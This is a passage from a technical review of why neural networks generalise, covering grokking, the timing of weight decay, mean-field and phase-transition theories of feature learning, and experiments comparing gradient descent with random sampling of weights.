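| Input to the hidden ReLU units | 128 (no real limit) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (no real limit) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
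| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished transformer needs only about 13 directions in the first matrix and 8 in the embedding, so most of these rank limits are high enough to allow the solution. But they didn't make networks generalise sooner or more reliably, and limiting the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising. The results are noisy because each setting had so few runs, as the odd result for rank 32 in the embedding shows. Even so, if low rank drove generalisation, imposing it should have helped somewhere. A network may need more directions to find the solution than to store it.

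These experiments do not rule out that removing memorising components helps. Mehendale and Chopra tracked the outputs built from the network's main frequencies separately from the rest. The generalising part was half formed about 2,000 steps before accuracy reached 95 per cent, and the memorising part was half gone about 1,000 steps before. The network therefore built the general solution first, then removed the memorised answers, and the steepest fall in rank came last. This order fits the circuit efficiency account, in which a new circuit takes over from an older one, but doesn't support the idea that compression forces the network to find the new circuit.

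### Architecture and the timing of weight decay

On the same task, the delay before a network generalises can be long or short depending on which shortcuts the architecture allows. Singh and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition and varied where they applied layer normalisation. The networks generalised fastest with normalisation only on the inputs to the hidden ReLU units, and slowest of the main versions with no normalisation. All of these versions eventually learned periodic features.

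Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation based on scale. Without normalisation, the hidden units can use the overall size of their input as well as its direction, which gives them an extra way to tell training examples apart. When the researchers removed the size information from a memorising network, its training loss rose steeply. The effect weakened as the network began to generalise. Normalisation does not help everywhere, though. When they applied it only to the part of the network that decides how strongly to combine information from different positions, the network failed to generalise within 10,000 passes through the data.

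Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found that the timing of weight decay mattered more than its total amount. Ali trained small transformers to apply two shuffling rules in succession, using only some of the pairs of rules. With weight decay throughout the 20,000 training steps, the transformers scored 91 per cent on unseen pairs. With decay during only one well-placed quarter of training, they scored 93 per cent, but with the same decay during only the first quarter, they scored 15 per cent, about the same as guessing.

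Starting the 5,000-step window of weight decay 100 steps later raised average accuracy from 15 to 61 per cent, and starting it 400 steps later raised accuracy to 93 per cent. Ali's explanation is that weight decay has to act after the network has begun to memorise but before memorisation is firmly established. The later window also ends later, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether the network benefits from less decay early on or more decay later.

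Ali found no such critical window for grokking on modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay of a suitable strength made networks generalise five times faster than decay limited to one period. Theories of slow drift would predict this, since each step with weight decay moves the network a little further from its memorised solution. The critical window seems specific to tasks in which a network settles early into one of two solutions.

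### Gradual features and sudden accuracy

Accuracy can rise suddenly even when the network changes gradually. Singh and colleagues found that the features of their transformers changed continuously throughout training, including the long period in which accuracy on new examples hardly moved. They conclude that these networks are mostly in the rich regime from the start, so a simple switch from lazy to rich training describes them poorly.

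Pracher and colleagues explain how features that grow gradually can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. A network answers a new example correctly when its margin, the correct output minus the largest other output, is above zero. As the useful features grow, this margin rises smoothly from below zero, but the answer changes only when it crosses zero. If many new examples cross at about the same feature strength, accuracy jumps. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the network's behaviour itself changes within a short part of the training run. The features of a large network may also switch abruptly, as in a physical phase transition, depending on how its many hidden units influence one another.

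## How does a large population of hidden units settle on one feature?

In a network with thousands of hidden units, no single unit matters much. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, uses this fact to avoid tracking every unit. It describes how one unit responds to the combined effect of the others, then requires that a whole population of units responding this way produce that same effect. Market prices work similarly. Each buyer responds to the price and no single buyer moves it, but their responses together determine it.

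### The loop

In a neural network, the combined effect reaches each unit through the residual. The units together produce the output, which determines the residual. The residual then determines which incoming weights a unit is likely to have, and this distribution of weights describes the population. A mean-field solution is a population that this loop leaves unchanged.

A 2026 experiment tested whether a trained network's residual would lead new hidden units to the same distribution as the network's own. The researchers trained a wide two-layer network on a target that depended on two numbers, so they could plot each hidden unit's incoming weights as a point in a plane. After training, the points formed a cloverleaf. The researchers then trained 2,048 new units, each alone, on the finished network's residual. Together the new units formed the same cloverleaf, and when combined into a network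 they reached a very similar loss. If the original units had stayed close to their random starting distribution, the new units would not have reproduced it.

The network had unlimited training data, so it had nothing to memorise. The result supports the central assumption of mean-field theory, that hidden units affect each other only through the residual, but it doesn't explain how the original network reached its cloverleaf.

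### Langevin training

To calculate the distribution of weights, theorists often study a modified training method. Langevin training is gradient descent with weight decay and a small random kick to every weight at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big(\nabla E(\theta_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi_t,\qquad E=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{n} r(x_k)^2$$

Here $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise and $T$ sets its strength. The error $E$ is a sum over examples instead of an average, so a larger training set counts for more against the noise. The weights never stop moving, but with small steps the probability of finding them at a given setting eventually settles at

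$$p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{E(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{T}\Big)$$

The same formula also gives a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each weight setting once we have seen the data. This holds if we assume, before seeing any data, that each weight follows a normal distribution with variance $T/\lambda$, and that each label equals the network's output plus normal noise with variance $T$. Running Langevin training for long enough therefore amounts to sampling from this posterior.

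This long-run state, or equilibrium, does not depend on the starting weights or on the path that training took. A head start for one unit could decide the outcome in the earlier calculations, but it does not affect the equilibrium. Results about equilibrium therefore don't describe how ordinary training proceeds, and how much of the outcome can be attributed to the optimiser is a separate question.

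### How the residual shapes one unit

The calculation starts with a single unit that has incoming weights $w$, outgoing weight $a$ and output $h_w(x)$. Let $\bar r$ be the average residual that the population leaves. The unit can reduce the error if its output correlates with this residual, which the following sum measures:

$$C(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bar r(x_k)\,h_w(x_k)$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the quantity that Kunin and colleagues call utility. In a wide network $a$ is tiny, so we can ignore terms in $a^2$ and multiply the unit's probability by $\exp(aC(w)/T)$. Before training, the outgoing weight has variance $v_a$, and each of the $d$ incoming weights has variance $v/d$. Averaging over the possible values of $a$ gives

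$$-\ln p(w)=\frac{d\,\lVert w\rVert^2}{2v}-\frac{v_a}{2T^2}\,C(w)^2+\text{constant}$$

The first term penalises large weights, and the second rewards correlation with the residual. The reward depends on the square of $C$ because a unit that correlates negatively can have a negative outgoing weight.

To close the loop, let $K$ be a table that records how similarly the population responds to each pair of training examples, and let $y$ be the list of targets. With $H$ hidden units,

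$$K(x,x')=H\,v_a\,\big\langle h_w(x)\,h_w(x')\big\rangle,\qquad \bar r=T\,(K+T I)^{-1}y$$

The angle brackets mean an average over the distribution $p(w)$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A solution is a residual that produces a distribution which in turn produces the same residual.

The same equations include the lazy regime. If $v_a$ shrinks in proportion to $1/H$ as the network gets wider and everything else stays fixed, the reward for each unit vanishes and all units keep their random starting distribution. For features to change in a very wide network, the reward has to stay large enough to compete with the cost.

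### New wells at non-zero overlap

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, solved these equations for a target that depends on a single direction $w^*$ of length 1:

$$y=z+\epsilon\,(z^3-3z),\qquad z=w^*\cdot x$$

The inputs are independent normal random numbers, and the hidden units apply the S-shaped function erf. The target has a linear part, which is easy to learn, and a cubic part, which is much harder to learn with random features.

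Suppose for now that the network has not fitted the cubic part. Only the part of $w$ that lies along $w^*$ can make a unit correlate with the residual, so a single number, the overlap $\Phi=w\cdot w^*$, replaces all $d$ incoming weights. In the experiments of Rubin and colleagues $v=0.5$, and the formula becomes

$$-\ln p(\Phi)=d\left[\Phi^2-\frac{u}{\pi}\,s\,(b-c\,s)^2\right]+\text{constant},\qquad s=\frac{\Phi^2}{1+\Phi^2},\qquad u=\frac{n^2v_a}{T^2d}$$

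Here $b$ and $c$ are the amounts of the linear and cubic parts that the network has not fitted. The number $u$ measures how strongly the data act on a unit. It rises with more training examples and falls with more noise.

Units gather around the minima, or wells, in a graph of $-\ln p$ against the overlap. With no data, the only well is at zero overlap. In 150 dimensions, $-\ln p$ is 73.5 at an overlap of 0.7, so random starting weights almost never have an overlap that large.

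The data lower this landscape by different amounts at different overlaps. For small overlaps, the reward comes mainly from the linear part and grows like $\Phi^2$, as does the penalty. As long as the penalty is larger, the landscape rises on either side of zero. At larger overlaps, a unit also responds to the cubic part. With $\epsilon=-0.3$, $c$ is negative, so the linear and cubic contributions add up inside the bracket before it is squared. The reward can then catch up with the penalty, but it levels off at still larger overlaps while the penalty keeps rising. This creates a new well on each side of zero, some distance away. If $\epsilon$ were positive, the two contributions would partly cancel and the effect would be much weaker.

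The table gives the height of the landscape relative to its value at zero overlap, with $d=150$, 700 hidden units and 3,000 training examples. The calculation determines $b$ from the loop and assumes the network has learned none of the cubic part.

| Noise $T$ | $u$ | Unfitted linear part $b$ | Height at $\Phi=0.4$ | Height at $\Phi=0.7$ | Height at $\Phi=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 0 | – | 24 | 73.5 | 150 |
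| 0.25 | 15.7 | 0.40 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 36.1 |
| 0.20 | 24.5 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 17.9 |
| 0.18 | 30.2 | 0.29 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 7.7 |

At a noise of 0.25, an overlap of 0.7 is about 150,000 times less likely than an overlap of zero. At 0.18, it is almost as likely as zero, while the overlaps in between are less likely. A separate group of units with large overlaps can then exist alongside the units near zero, so the population no longer has to spread out gradually from zero. Rubin and colleagues calculate that the wells become level at $u\approx30.2$, which agrees with this table, although they place the new wells at roughly $\pm1$.

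This is a first-order phase transition, in which a new state appears at a distance from the old one and takes over, as when vapour condenses into water. A small change in noise or in the number of examples then has a large effect. The change is sharper when $d$ is larger, because $d$ multiplies the whole landscape.

### Why only some units move

Once the new wells are as deep as the old one, units with large overlaps appear and begin to fit the cubic part. This shrinks the residual, which makes a large overlap less favourable. If all the units moved to the new wells at once, a large overlap would no longer be favourable enough to keep them there. The population therefore splits, with just enough units in the new wells to keep all the wells equally deep. Condensation stops partway for a similar reason, since each droplet that forms lowers the pressure that drives further condensation.

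As the data become more informative, more units leave the well at zero, until few remain there. Rubin and colleagues therefore distinguish three phases. In the first, all units fluctuate around zero. In the second, mixed phase, some have specialised, and in the last, nearly all have.

Features already change somewhat in the first phase. At a noise of 0.18, the variance of the incoming weights is about 0.020 along $w^*$ and 0.0033 in every other direction, because the reward widens the well at zero. In *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, Mainali (2026) describes how the new wells formed at the transition add a term to the covariance matrix of the hidden weights that acts only along $w^*$. If a tenth of the units moved to overlaps of $\pm0.7$, the variance along $w^*$ would more than triple. In principle, a researcher could therefore find the feature from the weights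 alone.

### From memorising to generalising

The transition greatly reduces the number of examples the network needs, because once some units point along $w^*$, only one cubic function of the inputs matters. A network with fixed random features doesn't favour any cubic function over the others. In 150 dimensions there are more than half a million independent ones, and the network needs about that many examples to find the right one. With only 3,000, it can fit the cubic part of the training labels only in ways that don't generalise to new inputs.

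Rubin and colleagues call this "assisted learning", because the easy linear part favours units turning towards the direction that the hard part depends on. They conjecture that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^3$.

To solve the equations, Rubin and colleagues replaced the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and new data. They acknowledge this and point to experiments on finite training sets, where the same features appear and the gap between training and new data is visible. The theory therefore explains why the generalising feature appears suddenly, but not how the network memorises beforehand.

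It does not calculate a delay either. It compares equilibria at different noise levels or amounts of data, whereas grokking happens during a single training run with fixed settings. A first-order transition could also cause a delay, because a unit near zero needs noise to carry it over the barrier between the wells. The typical waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. At a noise of 0.18 in 150 dimensions, the barrier is only about 1.6, which multiplies the waiting time by about five. In 1,500 dimensions, a landscape of the same shape would have a barrier of 16, which would multiply the waiting time by about nine million. Training might then stop long before it reached equilibrium.

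### Comparison with trained networks

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues ran Langevin training on 200 networks for each setting, slowly and for long enough to reach equilibrium. Each network had 700 units, so they could estimate the distribution from 140,000 overlaps. They then repeated the experiment with larger networks, increasing the input dimension, the width and the number of examples together, as the theory requires.

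The networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise of about 0.18, as predicted, and the change was sharper in larger networks. Before the transition, the distribution of overlaps closely matched the predicted curve, including very rare large overlaps. After it, a small fraction of the units had overlaps near the predicted new wells. Agreement was worst close to the transition, which Rubin and colleagues attribute to the networks' limited size. The test is demanding because the theory predicts a whole distribution, not just an error rate, but it covers only one simple target and networks trained to equilibrium.

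Rubin and colleagues also applied the method to modular addition, where every frequency is equally strong. They considered a network of squaring units trained on all $p^2$ pairs. Let $q$ be the squared strength of one frequency in a unit's incoming weights, assumed equal for both input numbers, and let $A$ be the fraction of the target that the network has not fitted. For each frequency, the landscape is then

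$$-\ln p(q)=p\left(q-uA^2q^2+\frac{\nu}{3}q^3\right)+\text{constant}$$

where $u$ again measures the influence of the data, with a slightly different formula, and the left-hand $p$ is a probability. The first term is the cost from ordinary weight decay. The reward grows like $q^2$, so it eventually outgrows that cost, and Rubin and colleagues added the last term to keep the weights finite. The new well becomes level with the one at zero when

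$$uA^2=2\sqrt{\nu/3}$$

The transition point therefore depends on $\nu$, the strength of the added penalty. Quadrupling $\nu$ doubles the influence the data must have for the transition to occur. Rubin and colleagues chose this penalty partly because it keeps the frequencies separate in the calculation, and they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural penalty.

For $p=401$ and 1,000 hidden units, the mixed phase runs from a noise level of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the unfitted fraction falls from 1 to 0.7 over that range. The units in the new wells have the same wave-like weights that *Grokking modular arithmetic* constructed by hand. These numbers come from solving the equations, not from training networks, and the training set contains every pair, so there are no new pairs to test. These results support the claim that the population switches abruptly to waves, but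 they are weaker evidence than the experiments with the cubic target.

### The right onset but too little improvement

*A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar theory on a harder kind of target. The inputs are 35 numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is the product of the first four. No single input, pair or triple gives any information about this product. There are 52,360 ways to choose four inputs out of 35, and fixed random features do not distinguish between them.

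Let $m$ be the share of the target that the network has learned, so that a fraction $1-m$ remains. The loop then reduces to

$$m=(1-m)\,R(m),\qquad R(m)=\frac{H v_a}{\kappa^2}\left\langle\frac{J(w)^2}{1+v_a\,Q(w)/\kappa^2}\right\rangle_m$$

Here $J(w)$ is the average product of a unit's output and the target, $Q(w)$ is the unit's average squared output, and $\kappa^2=T/n$ is the noise divided by the number of examples. The average is over the distribution of weights in a network that has learned a share $m$. If $R$ were fixed, as in the lazy regime, $m$ would equal $R/(1+R)$ and change smoothly. But aligned units correlate better with the target, which increases $R$, and this feedback makes learning start abruptly.

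The theory roughly predicted when a network of 512 ReLU units would begin to learn the product as the training set grew or the noise fell. After that point, the trained networks' error fell much faster than predicted.

The trained networks concentrated the task in very few units. In one of them, nine of the 512 units correlated strongly with the target, and these nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. In the basic theory, every unit is an independent sample from one distribution, and this distribution shifted only slightly towards the relevant inputs. Göring and colleagues hypothesise that the theory underestimates specialisation because averaging over the population removes the kind of race between units that Pinson described.

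### Self-amplifying selection of inputs

They added the missing selection without restoring the interactions between individual units. In the basic theory, all incoming weights carry the same penalty. In the extended theory, each input $j$ has its own penalty $\rho_j$, so the cost of the incoming weights becomes $\frac12\sum_j\rho_jw_j^2$. The penalties depend on the population through

$$\rho_j=\frac{\alpha_0+H/2}{\beta_0+\frac H2\langle w_j^2\rangle}$$

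where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are constants chosen so that all penalties start at their usual value. An input that the population already uses gets a smaller penalty, which lets its weights grow further, and an input that the population ignores keeps a large one. The technique comes from Bayesian statistics, where it has the name automatic relevance determination.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this amplification can be. In a wide network, the adjustable penalty on input $j$ is approximately $\rho_j=1/\langle w_j^2\rangle$. Suppose the penalty on each input starts at 35, and the data reward cancels 3.5 of it on a relevant input. With fixed penalties, the average squared weight on that input rises by 11 per cent, from $1/35$ to $1/31.5$, and stays there. With adjustable penalties, the next round starts from a penalty of 31.5, which the reward lowers to 28. If the reward stayed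 the same, the average squared weight would double by the fifth round and reach ten times its original value by the ninth. In the full theory, the growth stops because the reward disappears as the network fits the target.

These rounds are steps in solving the equations, not training steps. Göring and colleagues stress that the extended theory still describes only the equilibrium.

The following comparison covers trained networks and three theories of them.

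| | Start of learning as data increase | Error after the start | Use of hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks after Langevin training | Abrupt | Falls quickly | A few specialise strongly |
| Fixed random features | Gradual | Falls slowly | All keep their random distribution |
| Basic mean-field theory | Abrupt | Falls too slowly | All shift slightly towards the relevant inputs |
| With adjustable penalties | Abrupt | Close to the trained networks | A few specialise strongly |

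Across many combinations of training set size and noise, the extended theory closely matched the boundary between failure and success, whereas the basic theory predicted a blurred boundary in the wrong place. The extended theory also reproduced the unexpected finding that moderate noise, with $\kappa$ around 0.05, reduced the number of examples the trained networks needed.

Göring and colleagues also proved how much noise each theory allows before learning stops. For a product of $k$ inputs out of $d$, with unlimited data, the critical noise scales as

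$$\kappa_c^2\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}}\;\text{ (basic)},\qquad \kappa_c^2\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\;\text{ (adjustable penalties)}$$

Each irrelevant input makes learning harder in the basic theory but does not change the scaling in the extended theory. However, the extended theory's proof assumes that the weights on the relevant inputs are already slightly larger, by an amount that does not depend on $d$. It therefore shows how a small difference in the weights grows, but does not explain how that difference arises.

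*How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, a later version of the work by Göring, Nam and colleagues, attributes the basic theory's shortcoming to tracking only averages of the weight distribution. The loop must also include the spread of the weights on each input.

The good match depends partly on the choice of task. Adjustable penalties can single out an input, but not a direction that mixes many inputs equally. Suppose the inputs are normal random numbers and the target depends on one direction. Rotating that direction makes no difference to an ordinary fully connected network, because its starting weights and penalties favour no direction. The same rotation could leave the extended theory with no individual inputs to select. Göring and colleagues tested targets that depend on one direction, but that direction involved only a few inputs, and they acknowledge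 that the method may suit sparse tasks best. The extended theory is therefore good evidence that selecting inputs accounts for the missing improvement on these tasks, but it assumes the form of the selection instead of deriving it from the interactions between units.

### Beyond equilibrium and known features

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Dogan, 2026) studies stochastic gradient descent in two-layer networks whose target depends on a few input directions. At first, training changes the weights outside these directions without favouring any of them. Later, some of the irrelevant directions become much stronger than others, in a way that depends on the target, and this increases the error on new data. In simulations with ReLU units, the network generalised better when the directions of this irrelevant part of the weights were frozen. So feature learning can improve the useful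 part of the weights while making the rest more harmful.

Researchers have also tried to use mean-field theory to help find features not known in advance. PIRAMID, a research group that applies statistical physics to neural networks, studied the empirical neural tangent kernel, the measure of influence between examples that *Fruit of Preterition* compares to the G-matrix. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) had found that the kernel's strongest directions line up with the Fourier features, or waves, that networks learn on modular addition. By July 2026, PIRAMID had found that removing the corresponding directions from the weights reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random ones. In a small language model, the kernel's directions also matched grammatical features better than a standard method did.

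Lin's team hoped that mean-field theory would explain the match on modular addition and show whether it holds more widely. They wanted to test the observations that a gap separates the kernel's strongest directions from the rest once the network has learned the waves, and that these directions rotate towards the waves during training. The team worked through the equilibrium calculation by Rubin and colleagues and did a new mean-field analysis of the course of training. However, Lin announced in *Progress Report* (November 2026) that the programme was giving the kernel lower priority as a way to identify features. This decision doesn't count against the mean-field account of modular addition, but that account has not yet led to a general way of finding features in other networks.

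## Does the preference come from gradient descent or from the architecture?

The equilibrium in mean-field theory does not depend on the path training takes, yet its hidden units can still be biased towards useful features. Gradient descent may therefore explain only part of generalisation. Some researchers attribute most of it to the architecture, because it determines how many weight settings produce each function.

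### Two explanations and their predictions

According to the optimiser explanation, gradient descent from small weights tends not to reach solutions that generalise badly, because the features with the largest gradients grow fastest and leave little error for other features to fit. If so, the same network trained on the same data by another method could generalise much worse.

According to the volume hypothesis, the preference comes mostly from the architecture. Suppose we draw all of a network's weights at random, discard the network if it makes a single training error, and repeat. Under the hypothesis, most of the networks we keep will generalise, so almost any method of fitting the training data would usually find one that does.

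A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Let $p$ be the share of all weight settings that compute the correct rule. These settings always fit the training data. A setting that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples fits $n$ independent training examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Averaged over possible training sets, the share of fitting settings with an error above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most

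$$\frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p}$$

Even if the fraction $p$ of weight settings that compute the rule is only $10^{-30}$, 1,474 examples are enough to ensure that 99 per cent of the settings that fit them have an error of at most 5 per cent. The number of weights affects how many examples are needed only through $p$. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares this with choosing from a list of about $1/p$ functions, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$.

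Random sampling can favour a shared feature even in the earlier model, which has one shared and two private features on separate two-layer paths. If we draw its six weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and keep only the settings that fit the training examples, the shared feature supplies more than half of the output in about 82 per cent of them. Using the shared feature requires only one path to have the right strength, while memorising requires two. This preference involves no growth or competition, but it depends on the size of the weights. With a standard deviation of 10, more than half of the fitting settings have a shared contribution above 2 or below −2, offset by private contributions of the opposite sign, and these settings fail on new examples.

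Several familiar observations are consistent with both explanations.

| Observation | Volume hypothesis | Optimiser explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Networks generalise from true labels but can also fit random ones | Expected | Expected |
| More training examples improve generalisation | Expected | Expected |
| A new activation function changes what a network learns | Expected | Expected |
| Random sampling generalises as well as gradient descent | Expected | Not expected |
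| Rescaling the starting weights of a ReLU classifier changes its final accuracy | Not expected | Expected |
| Equalising growth rates changes which solution a network finds | Not expected | Expected |

Dragutinović and colleagues' routing experiment is already one example of the last observation. The other two observations require either a way to sample networks that fit the data or a controlled change to the starting weights.

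"Volume" can also mean the size of the region around one solution. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a solution twice as flat in each of $N$ directions fills $2^N$ times the volume, and reports that solutions from training on deliberately wrong labels fill much smaller regions. This difference in size may explain why ordinary training rarely finds such solutions. It doesn't show that most weights that fit the training data generalise, since many small regions can together fill more space than one large region.

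### Comparing trained networks with Bayesian sampling

The closest match between training and sampling comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They repeated this a million times from new random weights, stopping each run after the first pass in which the network classified every training image correctly, and recorded how each network classified the same 100 test images.

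There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images with two classes, and more than half of them contain between 47 and 53 errors. The trained networks averaged 1.88 errors. A million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior, which represents random networks that fit the training data, averaged 1.61. The two methods found 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples.

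Mingard's team found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and with several variants of gradient descent. On the radar data, with 301 training examples, the error was 4.59 per cent with the Adam optimiser and 5.41 per cent with sampling. They conclude that generalisation comes mainly from the preference present in random networks, and that the choice of optimiser makes smaller differences.

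However, they used Gaussian processes instead of sampling the networks' weights directly, because randomly chosen weights would almost never fit 10,000 images. Gaussian processes describe random networks exactly only when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. In that limit, hidden features keep their random starting distribution, as in the lazy regime. The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent's results agree with those of a method that doesn't learn features, on tasks where random features already work well. It provides little evidence about tasks where fixed random features learn slowly, such as the product of four hidden inputs studied by Göring and colleagues.

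### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a "guess and check" method, which repeatedly draws all of a network's weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fits the training data. They applied it to versions of LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the test sets contained 10,000 images. The classifier is flexible enough to fit the training images while getting every test image wrong.

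Guess and check generalised about as well as stochastic gradient descent when Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar training losses. They acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a high loss. They also tested two gradient-free searches on larger training sets with more classes. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search looks for improvements near the best weights found so far. Both were about as accurate as gradient descent. They noted that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search can itself favour some solutions over others.

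In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the guessing experiment and traced much of the agreement between gradient descent and guess and check to the starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks from each method that correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, gradient descent scored 83.6 per cent on new images and guess and check scored 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to each layer's width, gradient descent scored 96.3 per cent, while guess and check did not improve.

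Weights between −1 and 1 are large enough in this network to make its outputs large. As soon as it classifies all the training images correctly, the loss is tiny and the gradient is almost zero, so the weights stay close to their starting values. The original comparison therefore made gradient descent behave much like random sampling. Guess and check doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

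In another test, Peleg and Hein first found networks that fitted the 16 images by guessing, then trained them with gradient descent. Accuracy on new images improved in almost every case. If most fitting networks already generalised as well as trained ones, this training would have made little difference. This is strong evidence that gradient descent has a separate effect, at least with so few examples.

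### What happens with more data?

The counting argument predicts that random sampling should improve as the training set grows, but guessing soon becomes impractical. Pakman's team therefore estimated how many networks fit the data by restricting every weight to +1 or −1 and using the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics, which took 645 hours in the slowest case. The algorithm moves through the possible weight settings at random, but becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. From the strength of this correction, the team estimated how common each combination is.

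The table shows accuracy on new images for the team's basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. The random sampling figure is the most common accuracy among sampled networks that fit every training image.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Errors from sampling relative to gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 times |
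| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 times |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 times |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as the training set grows. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with simulations on larger datasets, in which the typical fitting network often generalised as well as a carefully trained one. The narrowing accuracy gap between sampling and gradient descent supports Pakman and colleagues, but the last column is less clear. On MNIST, sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap narrows partly because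 both methods are approaching 100 per cent accuracy.

Binary weights also limit what the experiment can show about layer feedback. Every weight has size 1 when the network computes its output, so a growing weight in one layer can't speed up learning in another. The advantage of gradient descent here must come from something else, such as the stronger push that many examples give to a shared feature.

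### The theorem about deep lifts

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains, for a deliberately crude optimiser, why random weights should compute a simple rule. The optimiser picks uniformly at random from all ReLU networks with width $W$, depth $D$ and weights between $-M$ and $M$ that reproduce each training target to within a small tolerance $\tau$. Nobody could run this procedure on a large network, but it removes any preference that comes from the optimiser.

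The main theorem assumes that a smaller network, with width $w<W$ and depth $d\le D$, matches the true function to within $\tau/2$ on every possible input. The learner doesn't need to know this smaller network. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the chosen network is wrong by more than $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs.

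The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. Suppose the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 100. Ten units in each layer of the large network copy the small network, and negative offsets keep the other 90 at zero. Of the 10,000 weights between two layers, the 100 that connect the copying units to each other must stay near their original values, and the 900 that lead from copying units to zeroed units must stay small. The other 9,000 weights start at zeroed units, so they can take any allowed value without affecting the output.

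Only $wW$ weights per layer are therefore constrained, or about $wWD$ in total. Each constraint reduces the volume by some factor. In general, the logarithm of this factor grows with $d$, because a small change in one layer can have a larger effect after passing through others. Using the resulting volume as $p$ in the counting argument gives the theorem. An earlier result, in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), assumed weights from a finite set, where exact copies of the small network make up a positive share of all settings. With continuous weights, exact copies have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to prove that nearby weights work almost as well.

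They also allow an adversary to change up to $m$ training targets by a limited amount. The chosen network must fit the altered targets, but the theorem measures its errors against the true function. The bound becomes

$$\frac{W\,(wD+m)\,d}{n}$$

again apart from logarithms and constants. To prove it, they add narrow spikes to the small network, each of which corrects the output at one altered example and leaves almost all other inputs unaffected. These spikes are memorising features in the sense used here. They show that a fairly small network can fit the wrong targets and still follow the rule elsewhere, though the typical sampled network need not contain them. The extra assumptions are that the large network has room for about $m/D$ spikes per layer, that the weights can be large enough to make the spikes narrow, and that the inputs are not too concentrated along one coordinate.

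Madhow and Wang thus prove that a preference for generalising solutions can exist without gradient descent, but their guarantee is weak for realistic networks. For $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=100$ and $D=5$, it requires far more than 15,000 examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. If 1 per cent of the targets are wrong, the term $Wmd/n$ alone equals 3. The bound is on a share of inputs, so any value above 1 is uninformative. The theorem also does not compare random sampling with gradient descent, so gradient descent could still add substantially to the preference.

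### Does a larger network make guessing better or worse?

A 2025 theoretical study of matrix factorisation proved that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent. In matrix factorisation, the learner recovers a matrix from incomplete information by writing it as a product of other matrices. The number of matrices corresponds to a network's depth, and their inner size to its width. The study covered versions with and without non-linear functions between the matrices. It proved that guess and check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows.

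For example, suppose we know that three entries of a 2×2 matrix are 1. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must also be 1.

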